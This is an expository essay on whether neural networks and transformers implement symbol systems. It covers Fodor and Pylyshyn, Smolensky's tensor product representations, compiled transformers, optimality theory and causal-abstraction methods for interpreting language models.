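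Some networks do solve the problem. One has a single input unit, whose activation can be any number, and passes that number to a single output unit through a weight of 1. Another applies one small copying network to each digit in turn. Marcus counts both as implementations of symbol systems. For a network to count, it must make the same predictions as a reasonable symbolic procedure, and their intermediate states must correspond, so he isn't simply defining success as implementation. The digit-by-digit network meets this standard because its states match those of a program that repeats "copy the next digit" until the string ends.

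Marcus's argument is convincing for the networks he tested, but it doesn't directly apply to language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn to copy a 1 in the last place from examples of copying 1s elsewhere. It could instead learn that the last digit is always 0, because it also has information about position and the training examples fit both rules equally well. New words are also rarely as new to a language model as the last digit was to Marcus's network. The tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar verb into familiar pieces, which puts most new words inside the training space or close to it. Marcus left open how well networks generalise there, saying that it depends on the details of the network and the task.

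### Why the implementation still matters

Fodor and Pylyshyn think psychologists can largely ignore a network that implements a symbol system. They regard its speed, resistance to damage and tolerance of noise as facts about the hardware, just as one computer may run a program faster than another. Chater and Oaksford agree that one can specify a program without mentioning the hardware, but deny that this makes the hardware irrelevant to explaining what the system does.

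Chater and Oaksford give the example of adding two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second is 0. This procedure is correct, but adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds. Most people can do that sum in under a second, and some researchers had estimated that neurons are so slow that the brain can take only about 100 steps in that time. If the estimate is even roughly right, people can't be using this procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that the limit rules out nothing, since nobody knows whether the firing of neurons is the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answer that even if the true limit is ten or a hundred times higher, it still rules out a great many procedures.

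Transformers have a similar limit, and it is clear what to count. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can perform at most 96 successive rounds of attention and MLP computation before it produces a token. It can perform more only by writing intermediate results as text. A symbolic account of how it adds two numbers in one pass must fit within those layers, however well the account predicts the answers.

Chater and Oaksford also discuss errors. A computer could protect a memory by storing it in many places, but if enough of the copies fail, the memory is lost. In a distributed code that gives similar things similar patterns, a damaged pattern may settle on something related, so a person or network trying to retrieve the name of one fruit produces another, such as *apricot*. A purely symbolic description of the task, even if otherwise correct, doesn't predict which wrong answer will appear. Predicting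 that requires knowing something about the code.

Chater and Oaksford had a hunch that an efficient brain-like implementation of a conventional symbol system would prove impossible, and said that the way to find out was to try to build one.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers have since built symbol systems in transformers, though the results are not evidence about brains. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. As Smolensky and colleagues describe it, a RASP program starts with the sequences of tokens and their positions. The "select" and "aggregate" instructions together perform the function of attention by choosing positions and combining the values there. Other instructions change each item separately, as an MLP does. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs that check whether several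 types of bracket are balanced and that count, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues described Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

Smolensky and colleagues chose a task closer to what language models do. In *in-context learning*, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Their prompts contain an example question and its answer, followed by a new question of the same form. The model has to work out the template and fill it with the new material. The prompts include strings of random symbols so that the model can't rely on the meanings of words.

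They wrote the solution as a *production system*, a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. In theirs, a condition can only require certain variables to have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables. One compiler translates the rules into instructions for an abstract machine based on attention, and a second translates those instructions into a transformer's weights.

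An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing a *key* from that position with a *query* from the current position. The information it then reads is called the *value*. In the compiled network, the query and keys evaluate a production's condition, and the value carries out its action.

A toy version, much simpler than theirs, shows how this works. The example question is "a b" and its answer is "b a". The new question is "c d", so the network should produce "d c". Each variable has its own block of dimensions in the residual stream, and earlier productions have already filled in where each symbol occurs:

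| Symbol | Pair | Part | Place | Matches in the third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | question | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | question | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | answer | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | answer | 2 | 1 |
| c | 2 | question | 1 | 2 |
| d | 2 | question | 2 | 3 |

Three layers, each acting as one production, then find the first symbol of the new answer:

1. Each symbol in the example answer finds the same symbol in the example question and copies its place into a new variable, "source". The *b* that begins the answer gets source 2, and the *a* after it gets source 1.
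2. The position that has to produce the first symbol of the new answer finds the first symbol of the example answer and copies its source, which is 2.
3. The same position looks for a symbol with pair 2, part "question" and place 2. It finds *d* and copies it to the output.

The matching is ordinary arithmetic. Let place 1 be the vector (1, 0) and place 2 be (0, 1). Multiplying two such vectors number by number and adding the results gives 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. If pair and part have codes of the same kind, the total score in the third step is the number of variables that match, as in the last column of the table. The head puts all its weight on the highest score, so it reads only from *d*:

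h_i ← h_i + v_d

Here *h* is the vector at the current position, and v_d has the code for *d* in the dimensions reserved for the next output symbol and zeros elsewhere. To produce the second symbol, the network repeats the last two steps for place 2. The source is now 1, so it copies *c*.

None of these steps refers to *c* or *d*. The network would treat any other pair of symbols the same way, as long as they had codes in the right dimensions. "Source" is a variable, and copying is an operation that applies to whatever symbol fills it. The network meets Marcus's standard because its intermediate states correspond one to one with those of the symbolic program. Smolensky and colleagues' system also computes the labels in the table itself and handles slots that contain several symbols.

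### From possible programs to trained models

Smolensky and colleagues say that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Their compilers set every weight, and training may never arrive at those weights. Marcus made the same point about proofs that networks can approximate any function, which show that suitable weights exist but not that a learning procedure will find them.

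Unlike heads in an ordinary language model, which spread their weight over many positions, each head in the compiled network puts all its weight on one. The compiled network also has no MLPs, because the task only requires copying symbols. Smolensky and colleagues report that trained models complete the same kind of template with varying success, which would be unexpected if they were running exactly this program.

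They also prove that their programming language can express any computable function. It can therefore express the past-tense rule and the stored list of past tenses equally well, so a transformer-like network's ability to run symbolic programs gives no reason to expect a trained model to contain the rule rather than the list.

The construction does supply hypotheses precise enough to test. If a trained model used a variable like "source", changing that variable from 2 to 1 inside the network should make the model copy *c* instead of *d*. Researchers have found pairs of attention heads in trained transformers that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, which resembles part of this program.

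## The revisionist reading

Researchers who search a trained model for a variable like "source" might find a different symbol system from the one they expected. Pinker and Prince allowed for this in their middle position, the revisionist reading. The system's parts must still have meanings, and its behaviour must still be predictable from their form. But the theory may need different basic operations, since a network can easily add up hundreds of weighted numbers at once but has difficulty with a long chain of separate steps.

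The revisionist reading differs from the implementational one largely in degree. A revisionist expects radical changes to existing theories, whereas in Pinker and Prince's implementational scenario most of them survive mostly intact. Even in that scenario, though, Pinker and Prince expect that some unforeseen ability of networks may replace a complicated series of symbolic steps.

*Optimality theory*, which Prince and Paul Smolensky proposed in the early 1990s, is a good example of such a revision. It is a theory of the sound patterns of languages, and it grew out of work on networks. Some networks settle into the state that best satisfies many conflicting constraints, and in optimality theory a grammar chooses a pronunciation in much the same way.

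Take the past tense of *sweat*. On a rule-based account the suffix starts out as a *d*. One rule inserts a vowel to separate it from a *t* or *d*, and another turns it into a *t* when it directly follows a sound like *k* or *t*, which speakers make without vibrating their vocal cords. The order matters, because if the second rule applied first, the result would be "sweatet". Optimality theory does without the order. It ranks the constraints, here from left to right, and compares whole candidates (× marks a violation):

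| Candidate | No *t* or *d* next to another | Neighbouring consonants match in voicing | No added vowel | Suffix stays *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweat-d | × | × | | |
| sweat-t | × | | | × |
| sweat-ed | | | × | |
| sweat-et | | | × | × |

The first two candidates lose because they break the most important constraint. The other two add a vowel, but "sweat-et" also changes the suffix, so "sweat-ed" wins. The same ranking gives a *t* sound in *walked* and a *d* sound in *jogged*.

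This simplified grammar is still a symbol system, since it applies to any verb and gives a definite answer. A network could implement it exactly, but anyone searching that network for one rule acting before another would be looking for the wrong thing.

### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already defended a different position, which he called limitivism. He compared it with the alternatives by asking how accurate each kind of description would be:

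| Position | Laws about symbols | Laws about units and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | folklore | exact |
| Limitivist | approximately correct | exact |
| Revisionist | exact, after revision | exact for the part of the system that is a network |
| Implementational | exact | exact, but irrelevant to the theory of cognition |

He expected symbolic laws to be approximate because networks usually work by satisfying *soft constraints*. A connection pushes a unit towards being on or off, but enough opposing connections can override it.

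One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as how the current changes when a resistance increases. Ohm's law was not stated anywhere in the network, but given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network would settle on answers that obeyed it. With less time, or with a question whose premises conflicted, its answers could violate the law while still satisfying as many constraints as possible. Ohm's law therefore described the network's behavior under ideal conditions, which actual runs only approximated.

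Smolensky also sketched how a network could run a production system by storing each rule as a pattern of activity and retrieving the one whose condition best matched the current situation. A conventional production system does nothing when no condition holds, but this network could retrieve the closest rule even if the match was poor. Rules with exact conditions would describe its behavior correctly most of the time, and its method of retrieval would explain the exceptions.

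Limitivists and revisionists agree that symbols belong in the explanation and that the traditional account of them needs correcting. When a set of rules makes a wrong prediction, a revisionist looks for better rules, which might fit exactly, while a limitivist expects any reasonable set of rules to go wrong somewhere, because the system satisfies its constraints only approximately. So errors in a traditional grammar don't by themselves favour limitivism, since optimality theory or something like it might remove them.

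It isn't obvious that limitivism differs from the eliminative reading. Touretzky described Smolensky's article as a sort of "Eliminativist Manifesto", and by Pinker and Prince's definitions that description was reasonable. They treat approximation as typical of the eliminative reading, because no one would call a program an approximate description of the computer that runs it. Smolensky also compared symbolic theories to classical mechanics, which is strictly speaking false, and network theories to quantum mechanics.

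Smolensky thought a theory of networks should identify when a symbolic description is a good approximation and explain why. Quantum mechanics does this for classical mechanics, since it explains why the classical errors are negligible for something the size of a bridge. On his definition of the eliminative reading, any resemblance between the network and the symbolic theory is an accident, so there is nothing of this kind to explain.

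In commentaries published with Smolensky's article, three philosophers questioned why exactness should matter so much. Robert Van Gulick doubted that any formal description of the brain would be exact, even one in terms of networks, and thought it more important to ask which level of description gives the most useful generalisations. A language model's weights and arithmetic do describe it exactly, apart from rounding, but his question still applies because an exact list of several billion weights explains very little to a human reader. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued that symbols could still be real if a symbolic description fit only approximately. A network might manipulate symbols by doing arithmetic, even if imperfectly, just as people enter into contracts by signing their names.

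### The binding problem

None of this explains how a list of numbers could hold a symbol structure. The simplest proposal is to give each word or concept a vector and add the vectors. McCoy and colleagues use the example of "dogs jump". If *dogs* is [2.0, -0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then the sentence is [2.6, 1.5].

Adding vectors can record which concepts are present, but it ignores their order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To distinguish them, a network needs a way to tie each item, or *filler*, to its position, or *role*. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

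One solution is to have a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role, such as *cats*-as-subject and *cats*-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to do this, because they would have to learn so many vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, there would be a million. A network that built each pairing from a word vector and a role vector would need only 50,020.

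### Tensor product representations

In 1990 Smolensky published a general method for building such pairings, the *tensor product representation*, or TPR. It encodes a structure as

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

where f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. The grid has a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role.

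Suppose that the fillers are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and that the roles are first = (1, 0) and second = (0.6, 0.8). The encodings of AB and BA are then different:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ first | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B ⊗ second | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| AB (the sum of these) | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| BA | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

Another part of the network may need to recover the filler of a particular role, which is called *unbinding*. The obvious way is to multiply each row of the grid by the role vector, number by number, and add up the results. For the first role of AB, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The answer is (1, 0.6), or A + 0.6B. It includes some of B because the two role vectors overlap, and multiplying them together in the same way gives 0.6.

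A different vector, (1, −0.75), avoids the leak. Its product with the first role is 1, and its product with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Applying it to the grid gives 1 for the top row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the bottom row, which is exactly A. This vector is the *dual vector* of the first role. The dual vector of the second role is (0, 1.25), and applying it to the grid gives B.

In general, if u_j is the dual vector of role j, then

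T u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

because r_i · u_j is 1 for role j and 0 for every other role. Every role has a dual vector provided that the role vectors are *linearly independent*, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If this condition holds, unbinding is exact. Two dimensions have room for only two independent roles, so adding a third to the example would make some leakage unavoidable. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate in such cases. Interference of this kind also arises in superposition.

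The condition doesn't involve the fillers, so in this respect a role works like a variable. The dual vector for the first position would recover C or D just as well as A, even if neither had ever appeared there.

TPRs can also be nested, which solves Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of distinguishing "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The solution is to treat each clause as a filler and bind it to a role of its own:

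(John ⊗ subject + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ object) ⊗ clause 1 + (Bill ⊗ subject + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ object) ⊗ clause 2

Swapping Mary and Sally now changes the total, but the encoding gets large. With 100 numbers for each word, three for each role in a clause and two for each clause role, it has 600 numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies that again.

### Why the numbers look unstructured

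A real network has a fixed number of dimensions and no reason to lay them out in a neat grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more general form:

E = W(T) + b

W takes weighted sums of the numbers in the grid to produce a vector of the right length, and b shifts every such vector by the same amount.

Written as lists, AB is (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and BA is (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0). Let W replace the four numbers with four combinations of them: the sum of all four, the first and third minus the second and fourth, the first two minus the last two, and the outer two minus the inner two. Then let b add (0.1, −0.3, 0.2, −0.5). The results are:

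- AB: (2.5, 0.5, −0.2, 0.7)
- BA: (2.5, 0.5, 0.6, −1.7)

As in the simpler sum-and-difference code, no number here is specific to A or to the first position, but subtracting b and reversing the sums recovers the original grid. A network can combine that reversal with the unbinding step and compute the filler from these numbers with a single set of weighted sums. Recovery would fail if W had too few dimensions and discarded information that distinguished one structure from another.

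A claim that a network uses TPRs is therefore a claim about how its vectors relate to one another, and it could be false. Replacing A with C in the first position should move the vector by the same amount and in the same direction whatever letter comes second. If the shift depended on the second letter, no choice of W and b could make this kind of TPR fit. A network with separate vectors for *cats*-as-subject and *cats*-as-object would also pass this test. To rule that out, researchers need to check that fillers and roles combine the same way in pairings they didn't use to fit the equation.

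### Are the constituents really there?

TPRs appear to offer a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since they contain recoverable parts but don't store them separately. In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality, which helps to describe such cases. A representation has *concatenative* compositionality if its parts are physically present in the whole, as the letter P is in the written expression "P and Q". It has *functional* compositionality if general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, whether or not they are physically present.

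A number can have functional compositionality alone. If P is 1, "and" is 2 and Q is 3, we can encode "P and Q" as 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250. Factorising the number recovers the expression, although no part of "2,250" is a P. TPRs are similar, except that unbinding takes only weighted sums, which networks compute routinely.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this isn't enough. A classical symbol is present whenever an expression containing it is present, so it can have effects. When a network is in the state that encodes AB, it has only the numbers 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Applying certain procedures to those numbers would yield A and B, but if A and B aren't there, they can't cause anything, and it would be a mystery if the network behaved as though they did.

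The grid for AB lends this some support, because more than one sum produces it. It equals A ⊗ (1, 0) + B ⊗ (0.6, 0.8), but it also equals (A + 0.6B) ⊗ (1, 0) + 0.8B ⊗ (0, 1). The numbers alone don't determine which sum contains the real constituents.

Fodor and McLaughlin also said that systematicity has to be a matter of necessity. Someone could wire a network of Smolensky's kind to handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but could equally well wire one to handle only the first. Hadley pointed out that if this argument works against Smolensky, it probably works against every other network of the time. It may be a good argument against networks in general, or it may demand too much.

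The first objection appears to conflict with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that psychologists can ignore how a network implements its symbols. Whether a system stores its symbols side by side or mixes them together seems to be the kind of detail they meant.

Smolensky's own reply, given most fully in a 1995 paper, accepted that only the units and weights are causes but denied that this makes constituents useless for explanation. The reply rests on Smolensky's earlier idea that the same representation is a pattern of activity when analysed at a lower level and a symbolic structure when analysed at a higher one.

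The letters show how this could work. Suppose that a network has to turn AB into BA. It can do so by replacing each row (x, y) of the grid with a new row:

(0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y)

The top row, (1, 0), becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the bottom row, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (1, 0). The result is the grid for BA. The same weights reverse any two fillers. The only simple description of what they do for every possible input is that they exchange the contents of the two roles. That description refers to constituents, such as A and B, even though none of them appears separately during the calculation.

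A conventional program would usually need to temporarily store one item while moving the other, but here the exchange is a single step. This is also the sort of change that Pinker and Prince's middle position allows for.

Fodor (1997) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, whose subtitle says that it "still doesn't work". He described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a network had explained systematicity without classical symbols.

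An experiment can test whether a proposed constituent affects behaviour, though it cannot settle what counts as "really there". To replace the A in AB with B, a researcher would add (B − A) ⊗ first to the grid, after passing it through W if the network mixes its numbers. The network should then behave as if its input had been BB. McCoy and colleagues give the example of moving *clever* from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The model should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

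Such an edit also helps in choosing between multiple decompositions. Both sums for AB describe the unedited grid equally well, but they imply different edits for replacing one letter and leaving the other alone. If edits based on one sum work reliably for many fillers, while equally large edits in other directions don't, that is a good reason to prefer that sum. If Fodor and McLaughlin still insisted that the whole vector is the cause, the dispute would be about the word "cause", because both sides would expect the same results.

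Their point about necessity leads to a different experiment for language models. A transformer's design certainly permits unsystematic weights, so it makes more sense to ask how often training produces systematic ones. Researchers could train the same design many times, with different initial weights and on different texts, and see whether role-filler structure usually appears.

### Gradient symbols

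In an ordinary TPR each role holds one filler, and the filler is fully present. The mathematics doesn't require this. In 2014 Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis proposed *gradient symbols*, which can be partly active or share a role with other symbols. If a_i is the amount of activity, the encoding becomes

T = Σ_i a_i (f_i ⊗ r_i)

Suppose the first role holds 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B, and the second still holds B. The rows of the grid are then (0.7, 0) and (0.9, 0.8). Reading the first role with its dual vector gives (0.7, 0.3). Reading with the dual vector removed the leak in the earlier example, but it doesn't remove this mixture, because the mixture is part of what the network represents.

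Smolensky and Goldrick applied this idea to French in 2016. The *t* at the end of *petit* is silent in *petit copain* ("little friend") but pronounced in *petit ami*. Linguists usually assign the *t* to the first word, but French children also say "nami" and "tami" for *ami*, as if the consonant belonged to the second. On the gradient account, it belongs partly to both. *Petit* ends in a weak *t*, and *ami* begins with a blend of several weak consonants, including *t*. Neither *t* is strong enough to be pronounced alone, but together they are. To use invented numbers, if a consonant needs an activity of 0.8 to be pronounced, 0.6 from *petit* plus 0.3 from *ami* is enough, but 0.6 from *petit* before *copain* is not.

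This changes what a symbol is, because the *t* keeps its identity and can still fill a role, but it can now be partly present. The revised theory might describe a network exactly, which would make it revisionist in Pinker and Prince's sense. Ordinary symbols would then be a good approximation whenever the activities were close to 0 or 1, much as limitivists say. Gradient symbol systems include a process that pushes the network towards such states, so it usually ends up with one definite filler in each role.

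The added flexibility makes the theory easier to fit to a network and therefore harder to test. Every vector of two numbers is some combination of A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), so finding a blend of them in a two-dimensional network would not be evidence for the theory. To support it, the proportions have to predict how the network behaves. If a state really contains 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B, then raising the share of B should make the network more likely to treat the filler as B, and the same change should have a similar effect in other roles.

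## Which search results could tell the three readings apart

The prediction about blends of A and B is unusual in this debate because an experiment could clearly contradict it. Supporters of all three readings could accept most of what researchers have found inside language models. To see where they would have to disagree, we need to work out what each should expect from a particular search.

### Five searches

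The simplest search is to use a probe to decode symbolic labels, such as "plural" or "subject", from a network's activations.

Replacing a network's states with a symbolic formula is more demanding. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that reverses lists. Its encoder turns Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder uses that vector to produce Z M Q. They train a separate model, which can only produce tensor product representations, to match the encoder's vectors as closely as it can, then give its vectors to the decoder. If the output stays the same, the formula contains the information the decoder needs.

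Researchers can also edit one constituent, as when they move *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer.

Researchers can test the network on a new combination by leaving that combination out of the network's training, or test the formula by leaving it out of the data used to fit the formula. McCoy and colleagues test the formula by fitting it to sentences in which *scientist* is never the subject, then trying it on sentences in which *scientist* is the subject. The language model was presumably trained on many sentences of both kinds.

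Finally, researchers can check whether a set of rules or some feature of the network's code would have predicted its errors. The table shows roughly what a supporter of each reading should expect.

| Search | Eliminative | Implementational | Revisionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding labels | Probes can read many labels, but the network may not use them | Probes can read the standard theory's labels in the same way in every context | Probes read a revised theory's labels better than the standard ones |
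| Replacing states with a formula | Outputs change, especially for unusual inputs | Outputs stay the same with the standard formula | Outputs change with the standard formula but not with a revised one |
| Editing one constituent | The effect depends on the words and their context | The edit changes that constituent and nothing else, whatever the words | Edits are clean only for the revised constituents, which may be partly present |
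| Testing new combinations | Success declines as items become less like familiar ones | Success for every item of the right type | Success wherever the revised rules apply |
| Examining errors | Errors follow similarity and frequency, and no set of rules predicts them | Errors come from limits on carrying out the program, such as too few layers | The revised rules predict the errors |

An eliminativist has no reason to expect probes to fail, since Veres accepts that they find real structure and denies only that this structure explains the model's output. But an eliminativist can expect an edit that works for *doctor* to fail for *plumber*. An implementationalist has to expect the edit to work for both, and so does a revisionist if the researcher has found the right variables.

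### Results that all three can accept

Suppose a probe identifies subjects correctly 97 per cent of the time, a formula preserves 92 per cent of the outputs, and 88 per cent of edits work (these numbers are invented). An eliminativist can say that the rules are a good rough summary, an implementationalist that the network runs the program with some interference, and a revisionist that the remaining cases need a better formula. The definitions of the three readings don't specify how accurate a summary can be before it stops being rough, so adding a few points to each figure wouldn't settle which reading is right.

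Success at a task is even less decisive. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, set out the usual argument that a model has internalised a rule if it succeeds at a task the rule describes. This argument assumes that the model would have failed without the rule. They think the evidence for that assumption is missing, because nobody knows how well a system without rules would do. A model might handle unfamiliar words correctly just because their vectors resemble those of familiar ones.

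They tried to make such shortcuts misleading for T5, a transformer from Google. One task was to identify palindromes. In training, the palindromes used one vocabulary and the other sequences used another, and the test swapped the two. A model that had learned to associate the first vocabulary with palindromes would therefore give the wrong answer. On all four tasks, T5 did significantly worse with swapped vocabularies than with an entirely new one. When 1 to 10 per cent of the training examples had swapped vocabularies, T5 still failed to detect repetition but could handle the other three tasks.

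This is good evidence that T5 will use an association when its training data contains one, but weaker evidence that it can't learn the rule. The original training examples fitted both the association and the rule, as Marcus's even numbers did.

### What each side has to commit to

An implementationalist might treat errors as hardware noise, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn treated speed and resistance to damage as facts about hardware. In a transformer, this noise would have to be something like interference between overlapping codes, such as the stray 0.6B in the unbinding example. It can't be random disturbance, because the same text always leads to the same probabilities, apart from rounding, so an error in them will recur.

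That seems a fair defence if the program's other steps still work despite the error. Suppose a network adds 1, 2 and 3 and answers 7. The implementationalist says it computes 1 + 2 first, and a probe reads that sum as 4. If a researcher changes the sum to 3 and the network answers 6, the first step went wrong but the second works. If the answer is still 7, or depends on whether the 3 came from 1 + 2 or 0 + 3, the network isn't using the sum as the program requires, and calling the error "noise" would only protect the theory.

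The pattern of errors could also help tell the readings apart. An implementationalist can expect more errors on longer problems, because interference could accumulate over the steps of a program. Implementationalists would find it harder to explain why a network gets one sum right and another wrong when both need the same steps and the only obvious difference is that one answer is more common in the training text.

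Revisionists need to state their revised symbols before they run the test. Optimality theory, for example, ranks a small number of constraints, and a ranking worked out from half of a language's verbs should also predict the past tenses of the other half. Without such a requirement, a revisionist could keep adding a constraint for every exception until the revised theory only listed past tenses.

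Eliminativists have a similar problem, because a critic can always suppose that some unidentified association explains a model's success. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call this the unfalsifiability of non-symbolic explanations, and they see no simple way round it. A partial solution is to name the association. If a model inflects a new verb correctly because the verb's vector is close to those of familiar verbs, then moving the vector away from them should damage the inflection. If the model still inflects the verb correctly, that particular explanation is wrong.

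### What a failed search would show

Eliminativists expect probes, formulas and edits all to fail, but that failure alone would be weak evidence for their view. Researchers can only try so many formulas, and the symbols might be in a different layer or in a code that the method can't read. The failure would be stronger evidence if the same search succeeded on a transformer that Tracr had compiled from a known program, since that would show that the search can find a program when there is one. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, though, so this would still be a fairly easy test.

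For an implementationalist, a well-run search that fails counts against a particular program. If the program stores a sum and the network has no state that behaves like that sum, the program is the wrong description of the network, even if it gets every answer right. The implementationalist can then propose another program, but if its symbols are very different from the original's, they have in effect become a revisionist. A revisionist expects the standard formula to fail, so only the failure of the revised formula should count against their view.

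The symbols may also be outside the network. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a transformer could act as the processor in a larger symbolic system whose memory is the text it reads and writes. This would explain why T5 generalised much better when it had to write out a copied or reversed sequence than when it had to classify one, since a classifier has to do everything internally. If they are right, a search confined to the activations would miss part of the system.

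### Swapping an intermediate value

Even if a search succeeds, it may be unclear whether the symbols belong to the network or to the method that found them. Griffiths and colleagues say that progress on this question requires a philosophical account of when one system implements another, as well as better tools. The most precise account in current use is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and changing the network's state has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

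For example, a network that adds three numbers might do it by computing (a + b) + c, with a + b as an intermediate variable. To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, say 1, 2, 3 and 6, 3, 9. The researcher then takes the numbers that supposedly hold a + b in the second run and puts them into the first run in place of the originals. This is an *interchange intervention*. The output should depend on what those numbers really hold:

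| What the swapped numbers hold | Value for 1, 2, 3 | Value for 6, 3, 9 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a | 1 | 6 | 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 |
| nothing that the network uses | | | 6 |

An output of 12 fits the proposed algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps over many pairs of inputs after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

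In a distributed code, no separate set of units may hold a + b. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore use an *alignment map*, φ, which converts the network's state *h* into an equally long list of new numbers. One block of the new list stands for a + b. The swap takes place there, and the map then runs in reverse to produce an edited state for the network:

φ(h_new) = φ(h_base), except that the block for a + b comes from φ(h_source)

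Their method, *distributed alignment search*, starts with a proposed algorithm and trains φ to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts.

Even simple maps can match one network to more than one algorithm. Suppose a layer of the network stores (a, b, c) and the next layer adds all three at once. Let φ turn (a, b, c) into (a + b, a − b, c). The first input, (1, 2, 3), becomes (3, −1, 3), and swapping in the sum from the second input gives (9, −1, 3). Reversing the map gives (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12, as the algorithm (a + b) + c predicts. A different map, with a block for b + c, works equally well for the algorithm a + (b + c). Both algorithms would score 100 per cent, although the network never computes either sum as a separate step. Perfect accuracy therefore shows only that the answer depends on a + b, as it does in any network that adds correctly, and not that the network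 computes a + b first.

### Maps that do the network's work

The problem becomes much worse if φ can be any reversible function. Suppose a network computes b + c first, but slightly inaccurately: it stores a and b + 1.001c, then adds them and rounds the result. On the input 1, 2, 3, its state is (1, 5.003). If we replace 5.003 with 12.009, the second number from the run on 6, 3, 9, the network outputs 13, as it should if that number stands for b + c.

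A sufficiently flexible map can still find a + b in this network, although the map does the addition itself, using digits that the network rounds away. The thousandths digit shows that c is 3, so b is 2 and a + b is 3. To change a + b to 9 while keeping a and c fixed, the map sets b to 8 and returns the state for 1, 8, 3, which is (1, 11.003). The network then outputs 12, as the algorithm (a + b) + c predicts.

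Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is nearly always possible. Two of their assumptions match features of the example. Each layer must keep a distinct trace of every input, like the stray thousandths, and must have some state that leads to each possible output. They also assume that the network solves the task, that it has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do. Any algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of any such network, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs or earlier swaps. They show that, ignoring rounding, random initial weights almost certainly give a transformer the distinct traces.

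The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Such a map needs complete information about the inputs and the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. They therefore also trained maps of increasing power to see what happens in practice.

The first task was to decide, given four short lists of numbers, whether "the first two lists match" and "the last two lists match" are both true or both false. A small three-layer network learned to do this almost perfectly. With a linear map, an algorithm that first works out whether each pair matches fitted the earlier layers well but the third layer much less well, which on its own would suggest that the two answers are present early on and merge later. That difference between layers disappeared with a non-linear map, which let the algorithm fit every layer almost perfectly. The most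 powerful maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

In practice, even a powerful map doesn't fit every algorithm. One algorithm, which copies the first list and then works out the answer in a single step, scored about 50 per cent with every map, roughly what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the first list does seem to be recoverable from the network's states.

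The second task used Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. The models read sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and had to continue with the right name, here *Juana*. The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. A non-linear map nevertheless achieved perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. It did somewhat worse on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models.

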